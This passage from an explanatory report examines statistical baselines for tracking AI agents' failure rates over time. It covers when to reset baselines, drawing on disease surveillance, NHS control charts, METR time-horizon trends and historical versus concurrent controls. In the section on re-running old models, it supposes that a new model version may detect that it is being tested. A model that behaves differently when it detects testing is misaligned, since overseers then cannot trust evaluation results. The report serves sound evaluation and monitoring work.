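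and flags the week if the result is 1 or more. It gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that old outbreaks don't raise the expected level. At that setting, an agency that tracked 2,000 diseases could expect up to about ten false alarms a week.

*Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* tested three algorithms on 959 diseases with at least eight years of continuous data. The false-positive rate of the HPA algorithm, named after England's former Health Protection Agency, was typically about twice that of the other two. The rarest diseases had the lowest false-positive rates but still produced the most false alarms because there were so many of them.

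The trend term can hide a steady rise in failures. In the example of the agent whose failures rise by one a week, a model fitted to a long stretch of the rise would correctly predict one more failure next week than this week, leaving no gap to detect. A four-week average would lag behind the rise by 2.5 failures. The algorithm detects only departures from the trend, so a person has to judge whether the trend itself is acceptable.

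Old data also causes problems when conditions improve. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting* tested EARS baselines of 7 to 56 weeks in Ethiopia alongside methods that used five to seven years of history. When cases are falling, a long baseline makes the expected count too high, so a new outbreak can stay under the limit. The same could happen with an AI agent whose failures fall from 40 a week to 20 and then rise to 35. The rise would look normal against the original baseline of 40, but it would exceed the limit of 33.4 for a baseline of 20.

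Researchers sometimes freeze a moving baseline. *Changes in Health Care Access during the COVID-19 Pandemic* used the Farrington algorithm to study how Japan's use of health care changed between June 2020 and October 2021. Because Japan identified its first COVID-19 case in January 2020, the study used no baseline data from after December 2019. Otherwise, the disrupted months of 2020 would have been part of the baseline for 2021.

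### Marine heatwaves

Ocean scientists have debated whether to use a fixed or moving baseline. They call water extremely warm if its temperature is above a threshold for that place and season, often the 90th percentile of temperatures in a reference period. Many use a fixed period such as 1982–2011, but the oceans have warmed since then, so a growing share of days exceeds the threshold.

Amaya, Jacox and colleagues (2023), in *Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt*, objected that a fixed baseline will eventually produce a "perpetual heatwave". An official report that used one had found the Gulf of Maine in a marine heatwave for more than 80% of 2021. Fishery managers could not tell from the report whether the gulf was having more short bursts of heat or had simply become warmer. The difference matters because a fishing fleet can stop work for a few weeks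 during a short burst, but may have to change its target species or move for good if the warming is permanent. Amaya and colleagues proposed keeping the term "marine heatwave" for extremes against a shifting baseline, and using "total heat exposure" for the combined effect of heatwaves and long-term warming.

A reply, *Marine heatwaves definition duel heats up*, defended the fixed baseline, arguing that it reflects the growing damage to marine life. It argued that a shifting baseline could give people the false impression that extreme temperatures and their effects were hardly changing.

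Biology supports both fixed and moving baselines. Amaya and colleagues accept that a fixed threshold suits corals, which suffer severely once the water reaches a particular temperature. They also accept that short-lived species may adapt to slow warming but not to a sudden shock. For an AI model, the choice similarly depends on who bears the harm and whether they can adjust. If an agent destroys a customer's files, the customer loses just as much whether the failure rate rose gradually or suddenly. A programmer who checks every suggestion may get used to a slightly worse assistant, but could be unprepared for a sudden change.

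*Baseline matters* (Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested the options on thousands of simulated temperature records. With a fixed baseline, 10% of days in the reference period exceeded the threshold, by definition, and the share then rose until almost every day exceeded it. With a baseline that always covered the previous thirty years, the share rose from about 15% in 1931 to 20% in 2100, though one might expect it to stay at 10%.

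The lag explains most of the excess. The previous thirty years are on average 15.5 years old, so in waters that warm by 0.3 °C per decade, as the Gulf of Maine has, the baseline is nearly 0.5 °C too cool. That is a large error, because marine heatwaves are typically only 1–2 °C warmer than usual. The share kept rising because the simulated warming accelerated. Smith and colleagues could remove the effect by subtracting the long-term warming first, but they would need to know its true shape. When they subtracted a straight line from warming that followed a curve, they got spurious changes in the number of heatwaves.

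Smith and colleagues found that 96 of the first 100 relevant studies in their search used only a fixed baseline. They recommend choosing the baseline to fit the question and stating the choice clearly. The group, which includes Amaya, says it still disagrees about what to call a marine heatwave.

For climate extremes, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) recommends using a recent thirty-year baseline, updated every ten years, and also reporting results against 1961–1990 so that long-term changes remain visible. An AI evaluator could similarly compare each week with recent data and also report how it differs from the release tests. In the invented example of the slow rise, the recent comparison would show nothing unusual, while the comparison with release would show that failures had more than tripled in a year.

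People's memories also work like moving baselines. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described *shifting baseline syndrome*, in which each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. Each generation notices only the decline since then, so nobody recognises the whole loss. Staff turnover could have the same effect, much faster, in a company that runs an AI model. An engineer who joined in June didn't see how the model behaved in January, and will probably think June's failures are typical unless somebody has kept the old results.

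### A trend as the baseline

When evaluators expect a quantity to change, they can use its trend as the baseline and check whether a new model departs from it. The AI research organisation METR tracks one such quantity, the *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The later the trend's starting date, the faster the horizon doubled: every 196.5 days on a trend from 2019, every 130.8 days from 2023, and every 88.6 days from 2024.

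These trends give different verdicts on the same model. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and METR put its horizon at 214 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 109 days later. If the horizon doubles every *D* days, the value to expect for Opus 4.5 is

214 × 2^(109/*D*) minutes.

The table gives the results, along with the same calculation for METR's older set of tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes.

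| Start of the trend | Doubling time, new tasks | Expected for Opus 4.5 | Doubling time, old tasks | Expected for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 314 minutes | 195.8 days | 203 minutes |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 381 minutes | 165.3 days | 218 minutes |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 502 minutes | 108.9 days | 276 minutes |
| Measured | | 320 minutes (170 to 729) | | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) |

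On the new tasks, Opus 4.5 is almost exactly on the trend from 2019 but 36% below the trend from 2024. On the old tasks, it is above all three trends. The main reason for this difference is that the new tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and Opus 4.5's by only 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty, so the two sets may not measure quite the same thing.

The data can't rule out any of the trends, because the confidence intervals for Opus 4.5 (in brackets) include every projection in their column. The starting point is also uncertain, since GPT-5's interval on the new tasks runs from 117 to 480 minutes. Starting from 117 minutes, even the fastest trend would predict only about 274 minutes for Opus 4.5.

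METR also used both models to calculate the trends. Opus 4.5 was therefore compared with a trend that included its own results, and with so few models, those results may have affected the trend considerably. To test whether a model departs from the trend, an evaluator should fit the trend to earlier models only.

Even so, the choice of starting date can affect how people describe progress. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put growth in time horizons at about ten times a year, compared with about three times a year before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's doubling times imply growth of 3.6 times a year when measured from 2019, 6.9 from 2023 and 17 from 2024. A sixfold improvement in a year would therefore be well above the trend from 2019 but far below the trend from 2024.

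The measurements changed on 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in the curve it fits to each model's results. The formula included a penalty that made the curves too shallow, which inflated the strongest models' horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. An error of that size could change the January comparison. If the correction had taken the full 20% off Opus 4.5 and nothing off GPT-5, Opus 4.5 would be at 256 minutes, below all three projections. If it had lowered both by the same proportion, the comparison would stay the same.

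METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its time-horizon estimates. It has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and this alone often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. An evaluator can extend the trend line beyond 16 hours but can't use these tasks to check whether a newer model has departed from the trend.

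## When should a baseline be reset, and what should be left out of it?

A *reset* replaces the whole baseline at once, whereas a moving baseline drops a little old data every week. Evaluators usually reset after an announced change, after detecting a change in the data, or on a fixed date. How much they lose by dropping the old baseline depends on which of these prompted the reset.

### Three occasions for a reset

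When a change is announced, such as a new model version, an edited system prompt, a new tool or a new grader, the evaluator knows its date and cause in advance. Runs from before the change no longer belong to the same reference class as runs from after it. But an evaluator who discards the old baseline can't tell whether the new version is worse than the old one, which is often what users most want to know. If the grader changes, the old and new rates aren't comparable until someone regrades the old outputs.

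When the evaluator detects a change but doesn't know its cause, the old baseline is the main evidence that anything happened. Resetting it stops the signals, and engineers may then stop looking for the cause.

If a baseline is reset on fixed calendar dates, nobody can pick the date to flatter the results. Bahuleyan (2025), in *Application of Statistical Process Control Charts Rules, An Art or Science?*, reports that NHS England's data team advises dividing routine monitoring into blocks of two to three years, because long charts are rarely helpful if nobody recalls what happened five years ago. The drawback is that regular resets hide slow changes. In the previous section's example, the agent's failures rise by one a week, from 20 to 72 in a year. If its operator resets the baseline every 13 weeks to the average of the quarter just ended, the expected count exceeds the limit for four weeks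 in the second quarter, one week in the third and none in the fourth.

On all three occasions, the main danger is that a reset after performance deteriorates makes the worse performance the new normal. Suppose an agent that normally fails 20 times a week starts to fail 40 times, and its operator sets a new baseline from the weeks at 40. The upper limit rises from 33.4 to 59.0, so a week with 55 failures, almost three times the original level, produces no signal.

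### The rules hospitals use

Hospitals that track infections or waiting times on control charts also have to decide when to reset a baseline. NHS England's *Making data count* (2019), a guide for hospital staff, includes a flow chart that recommends recalculating the control limits only if three conditions are met: the process has improved or deteriorated by a statistically significant amount, staff can identify a real change in the process that caused this, and the new level has lasted for enough data points.

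The guide demonstrates the rule with dice rolls that represent successful patient outcomes, so higher numbers are better. The first 15 points are rolls of an ordinary die. A new treatment then begins, and the next 12 points are rolls with 20 added. The last three come from a special die that shows only 4, 5 or 6, with 10 added, so the results fall to about 15. A character called Reluctant never recalculates the limits, and the fall is easy to miss because 15 is still far above the original average of about 3.5. A second character, Shifty, recalculates after only four points of the new treatment, and the chart then flags three later weeks in which nothing had changed. A third, Measured, waits for 15 points, checks with the team that the treatment is established, recalculates from the date it began and finds the fall.

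Shifty's false alarm rate can be predicted from the number of new points. If results are normally distributed and the evaluator estimates both the mean and the standard deviation from those points, limits at three standard deviations give a false alarm about once in 13 checks with four points, once in 39 with eight and once in 115 with twenty. According to Bahuleyan, NHS England's team suggests waiting for at least eight points, and ideally 15 to 20, but says there is no formula. NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts* recommends at least 20 points for the most common type of chart.

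Other guidance also considers whether the change will last. *Introduction to the NHSRplotthedots package*, the manual for a charting tool, gives the example of two merged hospital trusts, where a reset is valid because staff understand the cause and expect the new level to last. *Common Pitfalls to Avoid*, a chapter of an online textbook on control charts in health care, also requires staff to expect the shift to continue, and requires the shift to be in the desired direction.

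These rules lead to different decisions when a model update makes things worse. Suppose an operator moves its agent to a new model version, and failures rise from 20 to 30 a week and stay there for five months. The rise is significant, its cause is known and it has lasted, so NHS England's flow chart permits a reset. *Common Pitfalls to Avoid* does not, because the shift is in the wrong direction. iSixSigma, a trade website for quality engineers, recommends keeping the old limits and fixing the cause where possible, and recalculating the limits only if the change is permanent and nobody can fix it.

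That last rule suits the operator best. If the old version is still available, the operator can switch back, so the old baseline is still the right standard. If the provider has withdrawn it, the old baseline would keep producing a signal in about one week in four, and engineers could easily overlook a new fault among these signals. They need a new baseline, though their reports should still show the old level. But "can't be fixed" sometimes means nobody wants to pay for the repair, so the team responsible for the agent shouldn't make that judgement alone.

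The operator also has an advantage over most hospitals because it knows when the update will arrive. It can start a new record that day and judge the new version against the old baseline until the record is long enough to provide a new one. The new baseline should start at the update, even if the data seem to shift earlier or later. *Common Pitfalls to Avoid* gives an example in which hospital infections fell after an intervention, but a run of low months had happened to begin three months earlier. Software that resets baselines automatically put those three months in the new period, which raised the old period's average and made the new period's average inaccurate too. The chapter strongly discourages automatic resets for this reason.

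When nobody has announced a change, *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) recommends checking regularly whether the baseline still fits. The evaluator compares the baseline with recent data that produced no signal, and keeps it if the difference is too small to matter in practice. During a slow deterioration, though, many of the weeks without a signal are already worse than earlier ones. An evaluator who finds a poor fit should therefore look at its direction and cause before updating the baseline.

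### Letting the data choose the window

Some methods decide from the data how much of the past to keep. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced one called ADWIN, which lets the window grow while its data look alike and shortens it when they don't. After each run of the agent, it works as follows:

1. Add the result to the window, as 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else.
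2. Cut the window into an older part with *n*₀ runs and a newer part with *n*₁ runs, and calculate the failure rate in each.
3. If the two rates differ by more than a bound ε, drop data from the old end of the window.
4. Try the other possible cuts, and stop when no cut gives a difference above its bound.

The basic bound is

ε = √[ln(4*n*/δ) / (2*m*)], where 1/*m* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁.

Here *n* is the total number of runs in the window, and δ limits the chance of wrongly shortening it at any one step. Suppose δ is 5% and the window holds 500 older runs with a failure rate of 10% and 500 newer ones with a rate of 30%. Then *m* is 250 and ε is 15 percentage points. The rates differ by 20 points, so ADWIN drops the older runs. If the newer rate were 20%, ADWIN would keep them, even though the 10-point difference would be more than four standard errors.

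ADWIN's bound is conservative because it has to hold for every split of the window and for any results between 0 and 1, so it is almost useless for rare failures. To detect a rise from 0.2% to 0.4%, it needs about five million runs on each side of the split, or ten years each at 10,000 runs a week. A variant that uses the low variance of rare failures needs about 65,000 runs on each side, or six and a half weeks each. Both versions assume that runs are independent, so a group of runs that fail together could make ADWIN discard a good baseline.

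Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep many possible windows at once and give each a probability. Let P(*r*) be the probability that the last change happened *r* weeks ago. When a new weekly count arrives, the method calculates π_*r*, the probability of that count given only the data from those *r* weeks. It then updates the probabilities:

no new change: P(*r* + 1) ∝ P(*r*) × π_*r* × (1 − *H*)

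new change: P(0) ∝ sum over all *r* of P(*r*) × π_*r* × *H*

The evaluator must choose *H*, the *hazard*, which is the chance of a change in any one week. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the probabilities to add up to 1. The update moves probability from windows that predicted the count badly to windows that predicted it well.

Suppose the agent has failed 20 times a week for so long that its level is certain. *H*, the probability of a change before any given week, is 2%, and after a change any level from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If 40 failures then occur in one week, the probability that a change preceded that week rises from 2% to 88%. With 30 failures, it stays close to 2%. But if the count stays at 30, the probability of a recent change reaches 15% after two weeks, 55% after three and 90% after four. By then there is a 78% probability that the change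 came just before the first of those weeks, so a new baseline should probably start with that week.

The method assumes that results are independent, that the level is constant between changes, and that each new level is unrelated to the old one. A slow rise breaks the assumption of a constant level, and the method may split it into a series of small steps. The hazard, or assumed frequency of changes, also has to suit the data. For records of coal-mine explosions between 1851 and 1962, Adams and MacKay assumed a change every 1,000 weeks on average, which would be far too seldom for a model updated monthly.

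Deadly explosions became rarer in the later part of those records, but the formulas would have treated an increase in the same way. ADWIN, too, uses only the size of the difference between the two rates. Neither method distinguishes improvement from harm unless the evaluator specifies which direction is bad. Without that specification, both make the automatic resets that *Common Pitfalls to Avoid* warns against. An evaluator could instead let the method reset the baseline once someone has confirmed an improvement, and have it keep the old baseline and alert a person after a deterioration.

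### A new model with almost no history

A newly released model has no past of its own to reset to. *Self-starting charts*, which Zwetsloot and colleagues trace to work by Hawkins in 1987, allow monitoring to begin after just a few results. They compare each result *x*ₙ with all the earlier ones:

*t* = (*x*ₙ − mean of earlier results) / [*s* × √(1 + 1/(*n* − 1))],

where *s* is the standard deviation of the earlier results. The term under the root allows for error in the mean, which is large at first. The chart converts *t* to a standard score that also allows for error in *s*, and can then add up the scores with CUSUM. If there is no signal, *x*ₙ joins the baseline.

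A change soon after release is a problem because the changed results quickly become a large part of the baseline. Bourazas's lecture slides, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), give an example with ten results around 0 followed by twenty around 1, all with a standard deviation of 1. The chart detects the shift, but the signal may weaken as the new results enter the baseline. By the end, the average of all thirty is about 0.67, so a shift of one standard deviation looks like a third of one. After 100 results around 0, the same twenty would have raised the average only to 0.17. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) calls the stable period before a change the chart's *learning time*. A chart with daily results has almost no learning time if a provider repairs its software three days after a launch.

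Zwetsloot and colleagues add that the charts depend heavily on their early estimates and require assumptions that can be impossible to verify. They mention a recommendation to review the early data once enough has accumulated. This would help an evaluator notice that the first week was unusual, but it would not reveal a failure that had been present from the start.

A simpler approach is to set a new baseline a fixed time after each release. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown uses the median daily pass rate from the first 14 days after a release as that version's baseline. The tests come from SWE-Bench-Pro, the benchmark that MarginLab uses. For Claude Code, the baseline was about 54% with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7. Three versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had baselines of about 58%, 54% and 56%. Brown keeps the earlier baselines on the chart so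 that a reset doesn't hide a decline from one version to the next.

After a month at around 65%, Claude Code fell to about 52%, which Brown calls a real and statistically significant decline. Brown's wording doesn't make clear whether 52% describes one day or a week, and the evidence is stronger if it describes a week. If the tracker runs 50 tasks a day, as MarginLab does, the 14-day median has a standard error of about 2 points. A single day at 52% is then only 1.8 standard errors below the baseline, while a week at 52% is 3.8 below. Brown also sells a service that lets customers switch between models, and so benefits if readers worry about decline.

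A fourteen-day baseline includes every weekday twice, but it is too short for the seasonal variation that AWS tells operators to capture. The first fortnight may also be unusual. For the first four or five days after Opus 4.7's release, Claude Code still had the instruction to write less. If that instruction lowered scores on this benchmark by 3 points, it would have lowered the baseline by about one point. A median protects well against a day or two of complete failure, but not against a small decline over several days, where it helps only a little.

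Waiting longer isn't always possible. Brown's data covers three Codex versions in 95 days, or about a month each. An evaluator who plotted weekly results would have four or five points per version, about as many as Shifty used. Daily results would give twenty points in under three weeks, but each point would be noisier.

### Past incidents in the baseline

Even a well-timed baseline can include weeks when something went wrong. In this invented example, an agent's weekly failure counts over twelve weeks are 14, 25, 20, 17, 26, 19, 60, 22, 15, 24, 13 and 25. In the week with 60 failures, a faulty tool update broke many runs. The table shows three ways to calculate the upper limit, which is always three standard deviations above the mean.

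| Weeks in the baseline | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 23.3 | 12.4 | 60.5 |
| Without the week of 60 | 20.0 | 4.8 | 34.3 |
| Also without the weeks of 25, 25 and 26 | 18.0 | 3.9 | 29.8 |

With all twelve weeks in the baseline, the incident raises the mean by 3.3 failures but more than doubles the standard deviation. The limit is then so high that even the week with 60 failures is within it. A later week with 45 failures would look normal, although it would be far above a limit calculated without the incident.

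A long-lasting problem also widens the limits. Suppose an agent fails about 20 times a week for ten weeks and about 40 times a week for the next ten. The standard deviation of all twenty counts gives an upper limit of about 65. NHS England recommends estimating the noise from the differences between consecutive points instead. Only one of those differences includes the jump, so the limit falls to about 48. This doesn't help with the single week of 60, because that week creates two large differences, one with the week before and one with the week after.

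Zwetsloot and colleagues treat removing data as part of setting up a chart, provided the evaluator has identified the unusual cause and can eliminate it. The week of 60 can be removed if engineers have found the faulty update and made sure that it can't happen again. Slowdowns from a server that is overloaded every few weeks stay in the baseline, because they are part of how the service normally works. If nobody knows the cause, the evaluator can reduce the week's weight, much as the Farrington algorithm does with past outbreaks. At a quarter of the normal weight, the week of 60 raises the mean only to 20.9. The median is 21 even with that week at full weight.

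The last row of the table shows what happens if the evaluator also deletes weeks merely because they were bad. The weeks with 25, 25 and 26 failures had no special cause and are part of the ordinary variation of an agent that fails about 20 times a week. Deleting them makes both the mean and the standard deviation too low, which lowers the limit from 34.3 to 29.8. If the agent doesn't change, its weekly count will exceed the original limit by chance about once in 670 weeks, but the lower one about once in 46. An evaluator who then deletes each week that exceeds the lower limit will reduce it further, until the baseline describes only the agent's best weeks.

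An incident left out of the baseline should still be recorded as harm. The 60 failures affected users, and a team that excludes every incident after fixing it could report a steady baseline of 20 while a new incident occurs each month. The evaluator should therefore list the excluded weeks with their causes and track how often weeks are excluded.

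## When is re-running the old model better than using old records?

The baselines described so far consist of old records. If the old version of a model is still available, the evaluator can also run it again, on the same tasks and with the same grader as the new version. Medical researchers testing a treatment have a similar choice. They can compare their patients with a *historical control*, a group of past patients, or a *concurrent control*, a group treated over the same period.

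Historical controls are cheap and let every new patient have the new treatment. Their main weakness is *drift*, the term Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020) use in *Summarising salient information on historical controls* for a difference between past and current data that has nothing to do with the new treatment. For example, general care may have improved, or doctors may now diagnose the disease earlier, so new patients start out less ill.

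### Treatments tested both ways

*Randomized Versus Historical Controls* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) compared two kinds of trial for six treatments. In 56 trials, the new treatment was compared with historical controls, meaning past patients. The other 50 were *randomised*, meaning chance decided who got the new treatment. The new treatment came out better in 44 of the 56 historical trials (79%) but in only 10 of the 50 randomised ones (20%), largely because the past patients had done worse than the control patients in the randomised trials.

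Selection could explain part of this. Chalmers, Celano and colleagues (1983), in *Bias in Treatment Assignment in Controlled Clinical Trials*, checked whether trials had spread prognostic factors (features that affect a patient's outcome) evenly between their groups. At least one factor was unevenly spread in 58.1% of non-randomised studies, compared with 14.0% of randomised studies in which recruiters could not tell which treatment the next patient would get.

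In *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*, the philosopher John Worrall (2002) was not persuaded that such comparisons discredit historical controls. The comparisons suggest that historical trials exaggerate a treatment's benefit, but he pointed out that this conclusion assumes randomised trials measure the benefit correctly. The historical trials may also have been poor examples. He cited a later paper, *A Comparison of Observational Studies and Randomized, Controlled Trials* (Benson and Hartz, 2000), which covered 136 reports on 19 treatments. The combined result of the non-randomised studies clearly differed from that of the randomised trials for only two treatments.

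However, Worrall describes those non-randomised studies as having concurrent controls. Both findings could therefore be right if using past patients as controls distorts results more than failing to randomise does. That would favour re-running an old model, which gives the evaluator a concurrent control.

A historical comparison can still be convincing when the difference is very large. Worrall's example is a lung condition that had killed more than 80% of newborns with it. Doctors in Michigan introduced ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and fewer than 20% of their patients died. They still felt compelled to run a randomised trial, because they expected colleagues to give the historical comparison little weight. Of the twelve babies in their report, eleven received ECMO and lived, and the one who received conventional treatment died. Worrall thinks that automatically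 downgrading historical evidence has done practical harm. The US Food and Drug Administration has sometimes accepted controls from outside the trial. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* (Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues, 2021) identifies 45 products that the agency approved with the help of such controls between 2000 and 2019, mostly for rare diseases.

Worrall also quotes Richard Doll and Richard Peto's rule of thumb that selection bias can easily produce a twofold difference in outcomes but not plausibly a tenfold one. By that rule, a rise in a model's failure rate from 0.3% to 0.6% would need a better control than old records, while ChatGPT-5's reversal in 2025 was probably too large to be explained by the use of old records. But the rule is about how doctors select patients, and a broken grader could change a failure rate by any amount.

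### Pocock's conditions

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock set six conditions for an acceptable historical control, which Hatswell and colleagues reproduce. The right-hand column shows how each condition applies to stored evaluation results.

| Pocock's condition for past patients | Equivalent for stored results |
|---|---|
| They received a precisely defined standard treatment, the same as the current controls | The records identify the exact model version, system prompt, tools and reasoning setting |
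| They took part in a recent study with the same eligibility rules | The results are recent, and the same rules decided which tasks and unfinished runs to count |
| Researchers evaluated the treatment in the same way | The grader and its instructions have not changed |
| Important patient characteristics had a comparable distribution | The task mix is similar |
| The same organisation ran the study, with largely the same investigators | The same team ran the tests, on the same kind of computers |
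| Nothing else suggests that results would differ | There were no known server faults, and the tasks have not leaked into training data |

Examples from earlier sections fail several of these. MarginLab's old results come from earlier releases of Claude Code, two different teams produced the August and October results for ChatGPT-5, and OpenAI misconfigured its first HealthBench tests of GPT-6 Astra.

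An evaluator can sometimes repair old records by regrading the stored outputs and reweighting the task mix, but recreating the tools and servers used at the time is much harder. The evaluator also has to know what changed. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* makes this objection to historical controls in medicine, where researchers keep discovering new factors that affect how patients respond.

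Pocock proposed using records of past patients that meet all six conditions to supplement a randomised control group, not replace it, so that a trial would need fewer new patients. Hatswell and colleagues say that real data only occasionally meet the conditions exactly, and they prefer to measure how much two studies differ rather than judge whether each condition is met.

### What randomisation adds

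Worrall disputes the claim, often made by researchers, that randomisation balances every factor between two groups, including unknown ones. He argues that it can't guarantee this in any single trial, and that with indefinitely many possible factors, at least one may well be out of balance. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* summarises a similar point from the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, that randomisation balances the groups only in expectation, over many trials. Worrall accepts one argument for randomisation, that it stops doctors from steering particular patients towards one treatment, but he thinks blinding provides the real protection.

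The statistician Stephen Senn thinks this criticism misses the point. In *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials* (2012), he argues that the groups don't need to be balanced, because the margin of error already allows for chance imbalances. He compares a trial to rolling a red die and then a black one. The probability that they add up to 10 is 1/12. Someone who has seen the red die should change this to 0 if it shows three or less and to 1/6 otherwise, but if the red die is hidden, 1/12 is still correct. Similarly, researchers should adjust for the factors they have observed and can rely on the known probabilities for the rest.

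Evaluators can avoid much of this dispute by giving both versions of a model the same task, starting from the same files. The tasks are then identical in every respect, including any the evaluators don't know about. Test conditions can still differ, for instance if the old version runs in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, when the servers are busier.

Senn's comparison of ways to order patients also applies to ordering runs of the old and new models. Strict alternation (ABABAB) always puts B one place later than A, so a steady trend affects them differently. The order ABBAABBA cancels a steady trend exactly. Randomising within each pair leaves a small imbalance, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but only this method makes the order unpredictable. That matters if people grade the outputs, because they could otherwise work out which version produced each one and mark it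 according to their expectations.

The evidence that randomisation itself changes results is weak. *In search of justification for the unpredictability paradox* (Howick and Mebius, 2014) examined seven reviews that had compared adequately and inadequately randomised trials, and six had found no significant difference. Howick and Mebius still recommend randomisation, partly because it makes blinding easier. An evaluator can shuffle the order of runs with almost no effort.

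### Running the old version again

To be able to re-run the old version later, the evaluator has to *pin* it, which means keeping its exact weights (the numbers that define the model) or requesting it by a name that the provider never reassigns to a newer version.

Suppose an agent failed 29 of 10,000 runs (0.29%) in January, and the evaluator has since replaced the grader and some of the tools. A new version fails 16 of 2,000 runs (0.80%). Compared with the January records, the rise is 3.4 standard errors. But when the evaluator runs the old version again, it fails 8 of 2,000 runs (0.40%), and the difference between the versions is only 1.6 standard errors. The new version may still be worse, but the evidence for that is much weaker than it was when using the January records.

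When the old version is re-run, changes to the grader, tasks and tools since January affect both versions, so most of their effect cancels out. The effect cancels completely only if the changes affect both versions equally. A new grader may score the new version's style higher, and the old version may perform worse with tools that engineers adapted to its successor. The new version may also have been trained on the tasks, or may be better at detecting that it is being tested.

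A concurrent control also hides any fault that the two versions share. Anthropic's instruction to write less lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 equally, so comparing the two models with the instruction in place would not have revealed the problem. To find such a fault, the evaluator must run the old model with the old system prompt and software, or use the old records.

Fresh runs of the old version also use up part of the testing budget. Suppose the evaluator can afford *N* runs and has *H* old ones on record. The failure rate is about *p*, and changes to the grader, tasks and tools have shifted it by an unknown amount *b*. If the evaluator uses the records and spends the whole budget on the new version, the expected squared error of the comparison is

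*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*N* + 1/*H*) + *b*².

If the evaluator splits the budget equally between the versions, it is 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Re-running the old version is therefore better when

*b*² > *p*(1 − *p*)(3/*N* − 1/*H*).

If the failure rate is 0.3% and there are 10,000 old runs, a budget of 4,000 runs makes re-running better only when the shift *b* exceeds 0.14 percentage points, almost half the failure rate. With a budget of 20,000, a shift of 0.04 points is enough. When the budget is more than three times the size of the old record, re-running is better even if nothing has shifted. With a small budget, old records are therefore the better choice unless the evaluator knows of a change that probably had a large effect.

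### When the old version is out of reach

A developer can store its old models and re-run them, but an outside evaluator of a closed model depends on the provider. The provider may withdraw the old version or reuse its name for a different model, as happened with gpt-5-chat-latest. An evaluator who had saved only that name in August 2025 could not have run the August model in October.

Real customer use is hard to repeat even when the old version is available. An agent's database and the websites it visited will have changed, and privacy rules may stop the evaluator from keeping the requests. In a conversation, the user's messages respond to what the model said before, so replaying them to another version soon produces a dialogue that makes no sense.

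The operator could instead send a random share of new requests to the old version. Randomisation is more useful here than in a prepared test, because each request goes to only one version. Senn notes that patients join a trial one by one as they fall ill, so researchers can rarely sort them into matched groups beforehand. Customers' requests also arrive one by one. The drawback is that some customers get whichever version turns out to be worse.

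If the old version is no longer available, evaluators can at least re-run a different, unchanged model to check whether the measurement has shifted. The SpiralBench comparison used ChatGPT-4o this way, although OpenAI could have changed it. A model with downloadable weights is safer because evaluators can keep a copy.

Correcting an old failure rate for a change of grader depends on how the change affects each model's score. Suppose a reference model failed 1.0% of runs in January and fails 1.4% with today's grader, while the retired version failed 0.29% in January. If the new grader multiplies every model's failure rate by 1.4, the retired version would now score 0.41%. If it adds 0.4 percentage points to every model's rate, the retired version would score 0.69%. A new version that fails 0.80% of runs would be failing about twice as often as the retired version in the first case, but only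 slightly more often in the second. The two corrections would nearly agree if the reference model failed about as often as the retired version.

### Testing whether an API serves the same model

Before relying on a pinned version or old records, an evaluator can check whether the API still serves the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a two-sample test for this. An auditor sends the same prompts with the same settings to a trusted reference copy and to the API, then tests whether both sets of answers could come from the same distribution. For a closed model, answers saved earlier from the API could serve as the reference.

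Gao and colleagues use tests based on a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two texts are. In general, such a test calculates

average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

If the model hasn't changed, answers from different samples should be about as similar as answers from the same sample, so the result should be close to zero. To find out how large the result can get by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the samples many times and recalculate it each time.

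For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and a pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the model used to say "yes" 70% of the time and now says it 40% of the time, the expected score is 0.58 for two old answers, 0.52 for two new answers, and 0.46 for one of each. Adding the first two and subtracting twice the third gives 0.58 + 0.52 − 0.92 = 0.18.

The test needs no grader, so a change of grader can't affect it. But it can flag any kind of difference, including harmless changes in wording, and doesn't show whether the model has become worse. It can also miss rare failures. With only two possible outcomes, success and failure, a rise in the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.4% gives an expected result of only 0.000008, which is too small to distinguish from noise in any sample of practical size. Finding no difference therefore doesn't prove that old safety results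 still apply.

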